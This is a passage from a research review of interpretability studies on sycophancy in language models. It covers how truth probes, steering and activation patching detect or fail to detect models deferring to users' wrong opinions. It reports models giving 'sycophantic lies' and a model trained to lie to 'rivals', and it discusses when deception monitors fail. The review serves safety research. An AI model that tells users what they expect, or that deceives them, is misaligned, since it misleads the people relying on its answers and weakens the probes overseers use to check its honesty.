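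Label-free probes can also miss the answer when nobody has planted a distraction. Schouten and Bloem used a common-sense test that asks which of two events is the more likely cause or effect of a third. CCS had a median accuracy of 55% on it. The top-ranked direction from their own label-free method separated pleasant events from unpleasant ones, and the second-ranked direction predicted the right answer with 70% accuracy.

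These studies show which feature a method finds when it has no labels to distinguish the opinion from the answer. None of them measured how easily a probe could extract each one, for example by counting how many labels it needed to learn it.

The results with Alice are also limited evidence about users. She is a third party, and the prompt says that everyone copies her answers, which few prompts say about a user. Given that statement, a model that predicts text should predict that the speaker who says "I think it is" will copy her too, which may be why agreement with her was so prominent.

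One mention of Alice's view had a clear effect on Chinchilla and T5-11B, but the instruction-tuned T5-FLAN-XXL showed a clear effect only when the prompt repeated her view several times. Even with the five mentions the researchers used, the CCS probes varied with the random seed. The researchers suspect that instruction tuning made the model more robust. If so, results from base models may overstate the problem in assistants, although instruction tuning is different from training on people's preferences.

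Laurito and colleagues also found a weaker effect. On Mistral-7B, most CCS probes scored near chance on the reviews when Alice's opinion was present, but only a few had learned to predict her opinion, so it mainly stopped the probes from finding the answer. In other models, her opinion was often a distraction, though less so than in the original study.

They could not reproduce the company experiment in any of the three models they tried, and suggest that the models were too small to represent Alice's bias as clearly as Chinchilla did. Yet the bias strongly affected what the models wrote. Mistral-7B's own answers about companies fell from 96% correct to 39%, while most CCS probes on the same task stayed accurate. An opinion can therefore change a model's output without being the feature that a label-free probe finds.

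### Cluster normalisation

Laurito and colleagues also proposed a remedy that averages the two activations in each pair. The average keeps what the texts share, such as Alice's opinion, and cancels whatever flips between them. The method then clusters the averages and normalises each cluster separately.

Suppose one group contains all the prompts in which Alice thinks the review is positive. Every text in that group that ends in "positive" agrees with her, so subtracting the group's average removes agreement. Correctness survives because it varies within the group, where some reviews are positive and others negative. This works only if the averages do not also separate the reviews by sentiment, because the subtraction would then remove correctness too. Laurito and colleagues list this assumption as a possible limitation.

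The table gives the accuracy on film reviews in Mistral-7B.

| Distraction | Method | Standard normalisation | Cluster normalisation | Logistic regression with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | CCS | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Random words | PCA | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Alice's opinion | CCS | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Alice's opinion | PCA | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.85 |

When the prompt included Alice's opinion, cluster normalisation closed about 70% of the gap between CCS and logistic regression, but it barely helped PCA. Across the six models, it usually improved accuracy, though less for prompts with opinions than for prompts with random words, but it made the probes worse on Phi-2.

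Even after a distraction is removed, it remains unclear whose knowledge the probe has found. In another test, Laurito and colleagues asked Mistral-7B to judge claims that included common misconceptions. Adding instructions addressed to a careful "Professor Smith" raised the accuracy of CCS from 0.66 to 0.76. With cluster normalisation, accuracy rose from 0.65 to 0.76, so the result depended on the prompt about as much as it did without normalisation.

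### Tests on a newer model

Researchers still use CCS as a point of comparison. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) includes it among 16 methods for detecting false output from recent Llama and Qwen models. But it lags behind newer label-free methods even on ordinary prompts. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) compares it with a method that searches for logically consistent labels that the model can predict from one another. CCS scored 67% on school mathematics problems, compared with 77% for the newer method, and 63% on questions about common misconceptions, compared with 90.9%.

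Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) ran the best recent test of a planted opinion in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They gave the base version of Llama 3.1 8B mathematics problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution, and tested whether various methods could identify the correct one. In some prompts they added "I'm not sure, but a professor said the answer is", followed by the answer from one of the two solutions, chosen at random.

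This sentence lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Changing the punctuation of one solution usually made a difference of less than 5 points, and changing its tense less than 2. The methods included CCS, PCA and a probe trained with labels on number comparisons, so an opinion in the prompt can also be a problem for methods that use labels. Cluster normalisation did not noticeably improve CCS or PCA here, which casts doubt on how far its gains on film reviews carry over.

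The professor's answer is a more natural distraction than Alice's, since people cite authorities when they ask for help. It still isn't the user's own belief, because the user claims to be unsure.

Canavan and colleagues also tested political statements, whose political leaning is a prominent feature even with nothing added to the prompt. They asked whether each statement was factually correct, in a dataset where correctness was uncorrelated with leaning. Nearly all the methods that had no labels for this task gave answers that matched a statement's leaning better than its correctness. The only exceptions were methods that combined many PCA directions instead of relying on the first.

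## What happens to truth probes when the model defers to the user

The opinions in the last section misled probes trained without labels. Probes trained on statements labelled true or false avoid that problem, but may still fail when a user's opinion changes the model's answer. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested this mainly on Llama-3.3-70B, a chat model. Truth probes that worked across several subjects failed almost completely on answers the model had changed to suit a user.

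### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

The ordinary truths were definitional ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical ("Water boils at 100°C at sea level"), logical, fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") or ethical. Another model wrote roughly 1,200 claims for each of the first four kinds, half of them false. Each claim appeared as the assistant's reply to a request for a fact, and the probes' input was the average activation over that reply.

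The sycophantic lies came from multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics. Ying and colleagues first asked each question neutrally to get the model's own answer. They then asked it again, adding a biography of an expert user, such as a physics professor, who stated an answer. If the model answered A at first but switched to D when the user said D, they counted the new answer as a lie. They paired each lie with an honest case in which the same user said A and the model answered A.

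The model agrees with the user in both twins, so a probe that detected only agreement would score 0.5. To tell the twins apart, a probe has to detect whether the model would have given the same answer without the user.

Llama-3.3-70B deferred to the user on only 8.5% of the questions, and less often when it was confident or its original answer was correct. To exclude guesses, Ying and colleagues kept only cases in which the model gave its answer a probability above 0.5. Results were similar when they kept only questions the model had originally answered correctly. Still, "lie" may be too strong for some of these answers, since there is some reason to change a moderately confident answer when a professor disagrees.

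The other set reverses what the user expects. The prompt asks the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world, and a true or false statement follows. Ying and colleagues count the false statements as honest and the true ones as lies, because the user asked for false statements.

Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on the kind of data it was trained on. Probes trained on any one of the five kinds of truth also worked well on the other four, but their AUROCs were only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies and on the expectation-inverted set. Probes trained on either of those two sets also did badly on ordinary truths. A single probe trained on all the data did about as well on each set as the best specialised probe.

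The probe trained on the expectation-inverted set had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary truths, so it usually ranked false statements above true ones. Reversing its scores would give an AUROC of about 0.72, which means its scores did track truth, but with the opposite sign.

### Whether the truth is lost

These failures have three possible explanations. When the model defers, it may stop representing the truth, or it may represent the truth along a different direction. The original probes may also have been detecting whether a statement is what the situation calls for, rather than whether it is true, all along. The two match on ordinary statements, because an assistant asked for a fact should give a true one.

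The high scores within each set are strong evidence against the first explanation. When the model gives the user's answer, a probe trained on such cases can still detect whether the model would have chosen that answer on its own.

One can test the third explanation by working out how two ideal probes would score, one for literal truth and one for whether a statement is what the user expects.

| Test set | What counts as honest | Ideal probe for truth | Ideal probe for user's expectation | Probes trained on ordinary truths |
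|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary statements | True statements | 1 | 1 | Close to 1 |
| Sycophantic lies | The model's own answer | 1 | 0.5 | About 0.55 |
| Expectation-inverted | False statements | 0 | 1 | About 0.55 |

(For sycophantic lies, "truth" here means what the model believes without the user.)

Neither ideal probe matches both of the lower rows. The score on sycophantic lies is close to what a probe for the user's expectation would get, but such a probe would do very well on the expectation-inverted set. A mixture of truth and expectation would fit better, with the two roughly cancelling out when they conflict. The 0.28 also suggests that literal truth has some effect, because a probe that had learned only "this is what the user expects" from the inverted set would have scored well above 0.5 on ordinary truths.

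Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, shows how easily a probe can confuse the two. In this study, the prompt states a secret value of 0 or 1, and the user claims to be an ally or a rival. Training rewarded the model for telling allies the truth and rivals the opposite. With an ally, the true value and the answer the model is supposed to give are always the same, so a probe trained only on allies could be detecting either. With a rival they are always opposites, which gives

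AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1 − AUROC for the truth

A truth probe that scores close to 0 on rivals is therefore an almost perfect probe for the prescribed answer. One Gemma-2-9B model lied to rivals every time, and at its last layer, truth probes trained on allies had an AUROC of 0.006 on rivals. Probes trained on both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on the same activations. A linear probe could not do this using only the prescribed answer and the user's role, just as it cannot tell whether two features match when it has only the separate features, so the model must have kept some further information about the true value.

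However, the prompt states the secret value, so the probes might be detecting a copy of it. Jayabahu also tried a version in which an untrained model, instructed to deceive rivals, had to work out the value by comparing the lengths of two queues. Probes trained on both roles scored at chance up to layer 16 but reached 1.000 by layer 24, so the value could be decoded after the model had computed it. In that version, the model lied to rivals only part of the time. The probes trained on both roles also had about twice as many examples, including labelled lies, which a researcher may not have for a real assistant.

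High accuracy on honest examples does not rule out this confusion. For one of Jayabahu's prompts, a newly trained probe and one carried over from another prompt both classified every held-out ally example correctly. On rival examples, the newly trained probe had an AUROC of 0.080, while the carried-over probe had an AUROC of 0.986.

A conversation can also reverse a truth direction. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), Lampinen, Li and colleagues trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to separate factual from non-factual answers to yes-or-no questions. After they told the model that it was "opposite day" and gave it a few examples of reversed answers, the probe scored the wrong answers to new questions as more factual than the right ones. The researchers suggest that the probe had detected which behaviour the model treated as correct.

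To stop the probe from reversing, researchers added opposite-day prompts to its training data. The new probe stayed accurate on basic science questions during longer conversations, but it still reversed on the topic under discussion. In one role play, the model talked about chakras and eventually described itself as a god, and the probe then rated false answers about these claims as more factual than true ones. Replaying a script written by another model was enough to cause such reversals, while a science-fiction story presented as fiction had a much weaker effect. A probe that is still accurate on basic science may therefore be unreliable on claims the user has talked the model into.

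In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) provide simpler evidence that information about truth remains in the model. They told models to judge statements incorrectly, and Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on plain statements fell from 97% to 10%. Linear probes could still predict the verdict the model was supposed to give. That verdict is always the opposite of the correct one, so a probe that predicts it also predicts the truth. Long and colleagues think the model still represents the facts and switches to the opposite word in later layers, but they acknowledge that their probes cannot prove this.

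These studies all involve instructed or rewarded lying, or role play. In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) looks at users with mistaken opinions and replies directly to Ying and colleagues. Pandey trained probes on prompts in which the user proposes a right or wrong answer to a trivia question, then tested them on plain true and false statements. The AUROC was 0.83 to 0.85 in three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, but 0.61 in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

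Pandey says Ying and colleagues' probes failed because they also learned features specific to each task, whereas a difference of means keeps only what the tasks share. But according to Pandey's appendix, the transfer scores came from logistic regression on the full activations, the same type of probe that Ying and colleagues used. A more likely reason for the different results is that the two studies measured different things. Pandey's probes predict whether the user is wrong from activations at the end of the prompt, before the model has answered, and the data include cases where the model went on to correct the user. Ying and colleagues tested their probes on sycophantic lies, answers in which the model has already agreed with the user's mistake. A model's activations could encode the user's mistake at the end of the prompt and still represent the mistaken answer much like a true one while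 the model writes it.

The evidence fits a mixture of the second and third explanations. Models keep information that separates their own answer from the user's, but a probe trained on ordinary factual statements does not reliably detect it. This is partly because such a probe also detects what the situation calls for.

### Comparing the directions

The usual way to compare two probes is by the cosine of the angle between their weights, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. This is misleading in Llama-3.3-70B because nearly all the variation in its 8,192-dimensional activations lies along fewer than 100 directions. Weights along the other directions have little effect on a probe's scores but can dominate the angle.

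Ying and colleagues therefore weight the cosine by Σ, the covariance matrix of the test activations:

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / (√(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A) × √(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B))

In an invented example, activations have two uncorrelated numbers with variances of 100 and 0.01. One probe has weights (1, 5) and the other (1, −5). Their ordinary cosine is (1 − 25) / 26 = −0.92, so they seem almost opposite. The variance-weighted cosine is (100 − 0.25) / (100 + 0.25) = 0.995, because the first number accounts for almost all the variation in both probes' outputs.

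Across pairs of datasets, the weighted cosine between their two probes explained 98% of the variance in how well a probe trained on one dataset worked on the other, while the ordinary cosine explained 56%. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian et al., 2025), which found nearly perpendicular truth directions for different tasks, may therefore have overstated how different the directions were.

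The 98% figure explains less than it seems to. The weighted cosine equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. One probe was trained on that kind of data and classifies it almost perfectly, so any probe whose scores correlate closely with it will also do well. The measure shows that the probes disagree about sycophantic lies, but not why.

### General and specific directions

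The single probe trained on all the sets cannot be detecting only literal truth, because it has to rank true statements above false ones in the ordinary sets and below false ones in the expectation-inverted set. Ying and colleagues suggest that such a general direction may be a sum of several narrower ones.

They separated the two kinds by repeatedly erasing directions. They trained a probe on all the sets, removed its direction from the activations, and trained another probe on what was left. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 0.85 on logical claims to 1.00 on a test about insider trading, and the next few directions also worked across all the sets. After removing these, and then directions shared by smaller groups of sets, they trained probes on one set at a time.

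Most of the remaining directions classified their own set well but were near chance on the others. They failed to transfer partly because the method had already removed whatever the sets shared, so their accuracy on their own sets is the more informative result. In a separate test, erasing one kind of truth left probes for the other kinds accurate on their own data but stopped some of them from transferring. Many directions therefore seem to be shared by some kinds of truth but not all, which is the "spectrum" in the paper's title.

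Ying and colleagues then steered Llama-3.1-8B along both kinds of direction while it considered 1,024 factual questions. They measured

log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer)

where the wrong answer was of the same type, such as another person's name. Steering along a specific direction increased this difference by 0.05 on average, while the general direction reduced it by 0.07. The direction specific to sycophancy reduced it even more.

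These effects are tiny. An increase of 0.05 multiplies the odds of the correct answer over the wrong one by about 1.05, and steering had almost no effect when the model already favoured the wrong answer. The questions also didn't include a user's opinion, so the experiment does not show whether any of these directions makes a model defer to the user. Its results still indicate that the best direction for monitoring many kinds of lie may be a poor one for making answers more accurate.

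### Base and chat models

If truth probes fail on sycophantic lies because of how companies train assistants, they should work better on base models. Ying and colleagues found that they do. These are the AUROCs of probes trained on ordinary truths and tested on sycophantic lies:

| Llama model | Base | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 70B | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| 8B | 0.74 | 0.59 |

A 3B Llama model showed the same pattern. In two Qwen models, the difference appeared only with stronger regularisation, a penalty on large weights that makes a probe simpler. The size of the effect therefore depends on the model family and the probe.

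Ying and colleagues suggest that this change may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic. The comparison cannot establish this, because a model could represent sycophantic answers differently without giving more of them. The drop might instead reflect a change in what the ordinary truth probe detects. Training as an assistant gives a model a clearer representation of what it is supposed to say, and if the probe detects more of that and less of literal truth, it will do worse when the two conflict. Even in the base models, the probe's score of 0.74 is far below the scores above 0.95 that probes reach within each set.

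### When deference appears

Probes trained on deference transfer better than truth probes. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) describes a probe trained on answers to users who suggest something wrong. It kept an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.82 when users argued for their suggestion or challenged the model's answer afterwards. But its accuracy was only 50% to 52%, because the cut-off between "deferring" and "not deferring" no longer suited the scores. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* reports a similar shift for truth probes moved from bare text to chat. The ranking was preserved, but the scores had a different offset.

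Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer, so researchers can also look for the point at which they give in. Duszenko, Kazienko and Kocoń (2026), in *Sycophantic Anchors*, did this with science exam questions that each model usually answered correctly by itself. In a conversation designed to put pressure on the model, the user described some personal stake in the topic and then suggested a wrong answer. The researchers stopped the model's reasoning after each sentence and had it finish 20 times from there. If acc(k) is the share of correct answers when the model continues from its first k sentences, the importance of sentence k is

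Imp(k) = acc(k − 1) − acc(k)

A sentence is a sycophantic anchor if adding it lowers the share of correct answers by at least 50 percentage points (an importance of at least 0.5). In one example, a tsunami had destroyed the user's grandmother's village, and the user suggested that tectonic plate boundaries cause tidal waves. The model favoured the right answer, earthquakes and volcanoes, until a sentence that mentioned the village.

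Linear probes distinguished sycophantic anchors from sentences that had the opposite effect with 74% to 85% accuracy in four models. Duszenko and colleagues also probed the end of the prompt, before the model began reasoning, to see when deference becomes decodable. A single-author version of the study with the same title (Duszenko, 2026) compares the probes with classifiers that use only word counts. That comparison defines anchors more broadly, as sentences with an importance of at least 0.2.

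| Model | Probe at end of prompt | Probe at anchor | Probe, broader definition | Word counts, broader definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 55.1% | 72.9% | 91.9% | 76.7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.2% | 74.1% | 74.0% | 74.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 68.3% | 76.8% | 75.2% | 72.3% |
| Falcon-H1R-7B | 66.7% | 78.4% | 67.2% | 75.9% |

In three of the four models, the probe had already gained more than half of its advantage over guessing by the end of the prompt, before the reasoning began. Duszenko and colleagues describe the accuracies at that point as close to chance and conclude that sycophancy builds up during reasoning. That is a fair description of the fourth model, Llama.

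The Llama model was the only one whose activations clearly contained more information than the words. In Falcon-H1R-7B, word counts beat the probe by 8.7 points. Falcon combines attention layers with another component that carries information in a separate internal state. Duszenko and colleagues think the signal may be stored there, where their probes could not read it. As evidence, they say probes on layer 34 scored exactly 50%, but their main results give 79.3% for the same layer. Falcon's deference may instead just be easier to detect in what it writes.

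The number of anchors is also puzzling. In the Llama model, Duszenko and colleagues counted 1,462 sycophantic anchors in at most about 140 reasoning traces, an average of at least ten or so per trace, and the traces averaged only about 20 sentences. The importance scores in a trace add up to the accuracy at the start minus the accuracy at the end, which can't exceed 1. A trace can therefore contain ten drops of at least 0.5 only if accuracy repeatedly recovers in between. This looks more like the model wavering than one sentence committing it to an answer.

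*No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) supports the view that deference is hard to predict from a model's activations. It found no single direction in the activations just before the reply that usefully predicted whether a small Llama or Qwen model would give in when a user pushed back. The same method detected with an AUROC of 1.000 whether the user had pushed back at all.

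A model can also give in after its reasoning has ended. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, a 2026 study of reasoning models under pressure, examined cases in which the reasoning stayed correct but the final answer was wrong. In 84% of these cases, the correct letter was still the most probable one just after the reasoning, before the model wrote its answer.

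## What steering shows about which of these signals the model uses

In November 2026, Sadeghi and Becker reported that the direction that best detects a concept in a model's activations usually differs from the one that best changes the model's output. They tested directions for truthfulness and sentiment in three chat models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, at ten depths in each. In 59 of the 60 combinations, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference of means than the best direction for probing was. So if steering along an accurate probe's direction has little effect, the model may still use the concept.

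### Detecting a concept and changing it

Sadeghi and Becker's directions all have the form

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ₁ − μ₀)

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the average activations with and without the concept, Σ records how much examples of the same class scatter, and I is the identity matrix. A small λ tilts the direction away from axes with a lot of scatter. A very large λ gives the difference of means.

The best directions for probing had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. But for truthfulness, steering along the best probe's direction shifted the model's preference for the true answer only 21–64% as much as steering along the difference of means, when both had the same side effect on unrelated text.

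The invented example of a truth probe corrected for sentence length helps explain this. Only the first number depended on truth, and the probe's weights were 1.1 and −1. A push of length 1 along those weights raises the first number by only 0.74, because part of the push lowers the second number. Sadeghi and Becker could predict where steering would work best in all six of their main tests by assuming that only the part of a push that lies along the difference of means changes behaviour.

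The rule has exceptions. For sentiment, the best probe's direction steered about as well as the difference of means. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, compared the difference of means with logistic regression on Llama-3.1-8B. Logistic regression was better for detecting deception and high-stakes situations, while the difference of means was better for steering them. For sycophancy, the difference of means was better for detection and logistic regression was better for steering. They attribute this reversal partly to the data.

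Adding a direction and removing it can also lead to different conclusions about whether a model uses it. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, gave Gemma-2 system prompts describing three personalities that agree with people out of warmth, a wish for approval or fear of conflict. Linear probes distinguished the three perfectly from layer 14 onwards. Under a neutral prompt, adding eight directions for the approval-seeking personality reproduced 98% of that personality's effect on behaviour, compared with 86% for warmth and 40% for fear of conflict.

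To test whether the model needs these directions, Jain and colleagues removed them while the model was playing the personality, and computed

necessity = (D_removed − D_random) / (D_erased − D_random)

Each D measures how much the model's next-token predictions change after removing the directions, removing equally many random ones, or erasing the whole layer. The highest score was 0.063, so the model hardly relied on the directions, even though they had been enough to produce the behaviour. One likely reason is that Jain and colleagues removed them only at the last token of one layer, so later layers could read the personality from the system prompt again.

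Steering along a line may also miss information that the model represents nonlinearly. Duszenko and colleagues tried to predict how strongly reasoning models favoured the correct answer over the user's suggestion. A small neural-network probe explained 48–74% of the variance, 1.7 to 4.1 times as much as a linear probe.

### How a user's opinion changes the answer

Experiments can show without a probe that models use an opinion the user states. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, gave seven models of about 7 billion parameters each multiple-choice exam questions accompanied by a wrong opinion, such as "I believe the right answer is B". The models chose the user's answer 63.7% of the time on average. This share includes questions they would have got wrong anyway, so the opinion overrode a correct answer less often than that.

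To find where the opinion takes effect, Wang and colleagues used the logit lens. A model normally converts only its last layer's activation into a score, or logit, for each possible next token. The logit lens applies the same conversion to earlier layers, which shows what the model would answer if it stopped there. With l_x as the logit for option x, they computed

DS(x) = (l_x − lowest logit) / (highest logit − lowest logit)

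over the four options. The favourite option scores 1 and the least favoured scores 0.

In the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B, neither the correct answer nor the user's was clearly ahead in layers 1 to 10, with or without an opinion in the prompt. The scores separated around layers 16 to 19, with the correct answer moving ahead when the prompt contained no opinion and the user's answer moving ahead when it did. The correct answer never gained a strong lead when the prompt contained an opinion, so "override" is a slightly misleading word for the opinion's effect. The opinion seems to have stopped that lead from forming. The activations may still have contained the correct answer in a form that the logit lens doesn't show.

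Wang and colleagues describe a second stage in which the model's representations diverge more deeply. They used the logit lens to get next-token predictions at each layer with and without the opinion, and measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them. The divergence stayed near zero until the last layers and then rose sharply.

The delay may come from the measures rather than the model. Suppose the logits for the four options are (0.4, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) without the opinion and (0.1, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1) with it. The score DS for the correct answer drops from 1 to 0, but the divergence is only 0.02. If all the logits are ten times larger, DS changes by the same amount, but the divergence is 2.5. So a single shift in preference that grows stronger from layer to layer would look like two stages.

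Wang and colleagues then tested for cause and effect with activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of a model into another. When they copied Llama's layer-32 activation from a run without the opinion into a run with it, sycophancy fell by 36%. The reverse copy raised it to 47%. However, layer 32 is Llama's last layer, so copying its activation is close to copying the answer itself, and the result is weak evidence of where the sycophancy comes from. Patching layers 16 to 19 would have been a better test.

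### Claimed expertise

Users' claimed expertise had little effect on sycophancy. Wang and colleagues had users introduce themselves as beginners, intermediates or experts such as professors, and sycophancy changed by at most 4.4% in any model. The average activations for the three levels had cosine similarities of 0.90 to 0.997, so they conclude that models do not encode expertise.

A small difference between average activations can be easy to read if it is consistent. In the study by Jain and colleagues, activations for different personalities in the same situation had a cosine similarity of about 0.99, and linear probes still distinguished them perfectly. So Wang and colleagues would have needed to train a probe for expertise to show that the information was absent.

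The behavioural result may not hold more widely either. *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (2026) argues that descriptions of skill carry less authority than a recognised role, and that models may discount what users claim about themselves. It tested medical questions with attributions such as "A Board-Certified Physician thinks the answer is". *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) tested how models respond when users push back on economics questions, and found that they were generally more likely to yield to a claimed expert. In Mistral 3.2 24B and Qwen2.5 32B, claimed expertise raised the overall rate of yielding. In GPT-5.4, it only changed how yielding increased with the model's uncertainty.

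Wang and colleagues found 13.6% more sycophancy on average when a professor said "I believe" than when the prompt reported the same professor's view as "they believe". The experiments with Alice's opinion may therefore understate the effect of a user's own opinion.

### Noticing a mistake and giving in to it

Pandey studied a signal that helps models resist a user's wrong answer. He looked for the attention heads whose output changes most when the user proposes a wrong answer instead of a right one, and for those whose output changes most between true and false statements with no user involved. Across twelve models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, a median of 67% of the top heads were in both groups.

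Silencing these shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised sycophancy from 28% to 81% but barely changed accuracy on plain factual statements, which went from 69% to 70%. In Gemma-2-27B, removing the direction for "the user is wrong" from the activations raised sycophancy from 10.5% to 100%. These models evidently use this signal to avoid agreeing with mistakes. Pandey also reports that silencing the heads left Qwen3-8B's factual accuracy at 50%, but that is chance on true-or-false questions, so it can't show that the model's factual judgment was preserved.

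Like Cheng and colleagues' "user is right" rating, this signal combines the user's opinion with the truth. Removing it shows that a model uses the information that a user is mistaken, but not how the model uses the user's particular belief.

Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, 2026) looked for a signal that a model has given in to the user. They asked Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B questions about common misconceptions and then challenged the answers with "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" Their probes distinguished conversations in which the model abandoned a correct answer from those in which it kept the answer. On Gemma, a probe on the whole activation reached 99.6% accuracy at layer 15. A probe on the MLP, the part of each layer that processes every token separately, reached 97.3%.

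They then steered away from sycophancy along the probes' directions. The table shows the share of correct first answers that became wrong after the challenge.

| Change to the model | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| Probe direction, whole activation | 41.2% | 44.2% |
| Probe direction, MLP | 43.9% | 44.4% |
| Probe direction, attention heads | 34.4% | 25.0% |
| Random direction, attention heads | 45.1% | 42.7% |
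| Instruction to stay truthful | 40.7% | 37.5% |

The probe on Gemma's whole activation was nearly perfect, but it was useless for steering. Only steering the attention heads clearly improved on random directions. Genadi and colleagues took all their directions from logistic regression, though, and a difference of means might have worked better on the whole activation.

The heads with the most accurate probes attended mainly to the later part of the conversation, including the user's doubt. Genadi and colleagues suggest that steering these heads makes the model give less weight to that doubt. But the heads also attended to the model's apology, and a probe could score well partly by detecting phrases such as "You are correct to question me!"

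In Gemma, Genadi and colleagues also compared the sycophancy direction with one for truthfulness. Steering towards truthfulness made the model's first and second answers more accurate but hardly changed how often it gave in to the user, while steering against sycophancy made it give in less often. The two directions had a mean cosine of −0.22 across heads, and 32% of their top 32 heads were the same. They conclude that accuracy and resistance to users rely on different mechanisms.

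The separation isn't complete. Steering Gemma's heads against sycophancy raised the accuracy of its second answers from 42.6% to 53.6%. The published rates imply that more than half of this gain came from the model correcting wrong first answers. A direction that only made the model keep its first answers would not do that. In Llama, nearly all the gain came from the model keeping right first answers.

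Pandey disputes the conclusion of Genadi and colleagues, because the same attention heads can serve two tasks while writing in different directions. Within individual heads, his directions for "the user is wrong" and "this statement is false" had cosine similarities of 0.43 to 0.81. But the two results are compatible, because Pandey read activations before the model replied, while Genadi and colleagues used conversations that included the reply. The same difference explains why his results are compatible with those of Ying and colleagues.

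### Agreeing with users who are right

A direction for sycophancy might simply be a direction for agreement. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, tested this with arithmetic and simple facts. If c is the user's claim, y the model's answer and y* the correct answer, their two kinds of agreement are

sycophantic agreement: y = c and c ≠ y*

genuine agreement: y = c and c = y*

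They also studied sycophantic praise, such as "You are brilliant", and kept only questions that the model reliably answered correctly without the user's claim.

In Qwen3-30B, the cosine similarity between the difference-of-means directions for the two kinds of agreement was about 0.99 in layers 2 to 10, fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, and rose again from layer 35. The direction for praise was nearly perpendicular to both throughout. Vennemeyer and colleagues conclude that sycophantic agreement is a distinct behaviour with its own representation, rather than an overactive tendency to agree.

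However, one direction for agreement and one for truth would produce the same pattern. Suppose activations differ along u according to whether the response agrees with the user, and along a perpendicular direction v according to whether the user's claim is true. If all four combinations are equally common, the difference of means for sycophantic agreement is proportional to u − v, and for genuine agreement it is proportional to u + v. Their cosine is

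(|u|² − |v|²) / (|u|² + |v|²)

In early layers, a model can match the response to the claim before it has computed whether the claim is true. That makes v small and the cosine close to 1. The cosine falls to 0 once u and v are equally long. The result is good evidence that the activations distinguish agreement with a right user from agreement with a wrong one, but it could occur without a special representation of sycophancy.

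Steering seemed to change each behaviour separately. In Qwen3-30B, steering along the direction for sycophantic agreement changed that behaviour about 23 times as much as it changed any other, averaged over layers. The ratio was 6.8 in Llama-3.1-8B.

These ratios are less impressive than they look, because a single direction for agreement would have passed both tests. Before steering, the model agreed with every correct user and almost no incorrect ones. Genuine agreement therefore couldn't rise when Vennemeyer and colleagues pushed sycophantic agreement up, and sycophantic agreement could barely fall when they pushed genuine agreement down.

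Steering still worked after the directions for the other behaviours were removed, which rules out a single shared direction. Each behaviour's direction could still be a combination of an agreement direction u and a truth direction v. If u and v are equally long, u + v and u − v are perpendicular, so removing one leaves the other unchanged.

A more realistic test used questions about common misconceptions. The model agreed with a wrong user in 49.8% of its responses and with a right one in 5.8%. Steering against sycophantic agreement lowered these rates by 4.5 and 0.2 percentage points. Vennemeyer and colleagues report that, averaged over both directions of steering, the effect on sycophancy was about 26 times larger than the effect on agreement with correct users. Relative to the original rates, though, the drops were 9% and 3%, so much of the apparent selectivity came from how rarely the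 model agreed with a correct user in this dataset.

Buchan (2026) found that steering had a less selective effect. Steering against sycophancy along a difference-of-means direction also made the model less willing to affirm true statements, such as that the earth is round. At least some sycophancy directions therefore partly represent a general tendency to agree, and removing them can make a model wrongly contradict people.

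### Facts and opinions

Baez and colleagues built one steering vector from conversations in which a model did or did not give in to the user on a fact, and another from conversations about opinions. In Gemma-3-12B, the two vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.84, and steering with either one changed both kinds of sycophancy by 63 to 82 percentage points. Opinions have no correct answer, so the vector built from them can't depend on whether the user is right. At least in Gemma, then, much of what makes the model give in on facts must be a more general tendency to give in.

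In Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, the two vectors had a cosine of −0.11. Steering with the matching vector changed factual sycophancy by 22 points and opinion sycophancy by 59, while steering with the other vector changed them by only 11 and 19. With a single combined vector, Baez and colleagues could reduce opinion sycophancy to 14% before too many responses became unclear, but with two vectors at separately chosen strengths, they reduced it to 7%.

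Pandey also found separate directions for opinions and factual correctness, with cosines between them below 0.14 in absolute value, although the same attention heads were often involved in both. His factual direction tracks whether the user is wrong, and opinions can't be wrong in that sense, so this separation is less surprising than the one Baez and colleagues found in Llama.

### One direction in one weight matrix

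Noël, in *Belief Without Justification*, changed models' weights instead of their activations. A weight matrix W can be written as a sum

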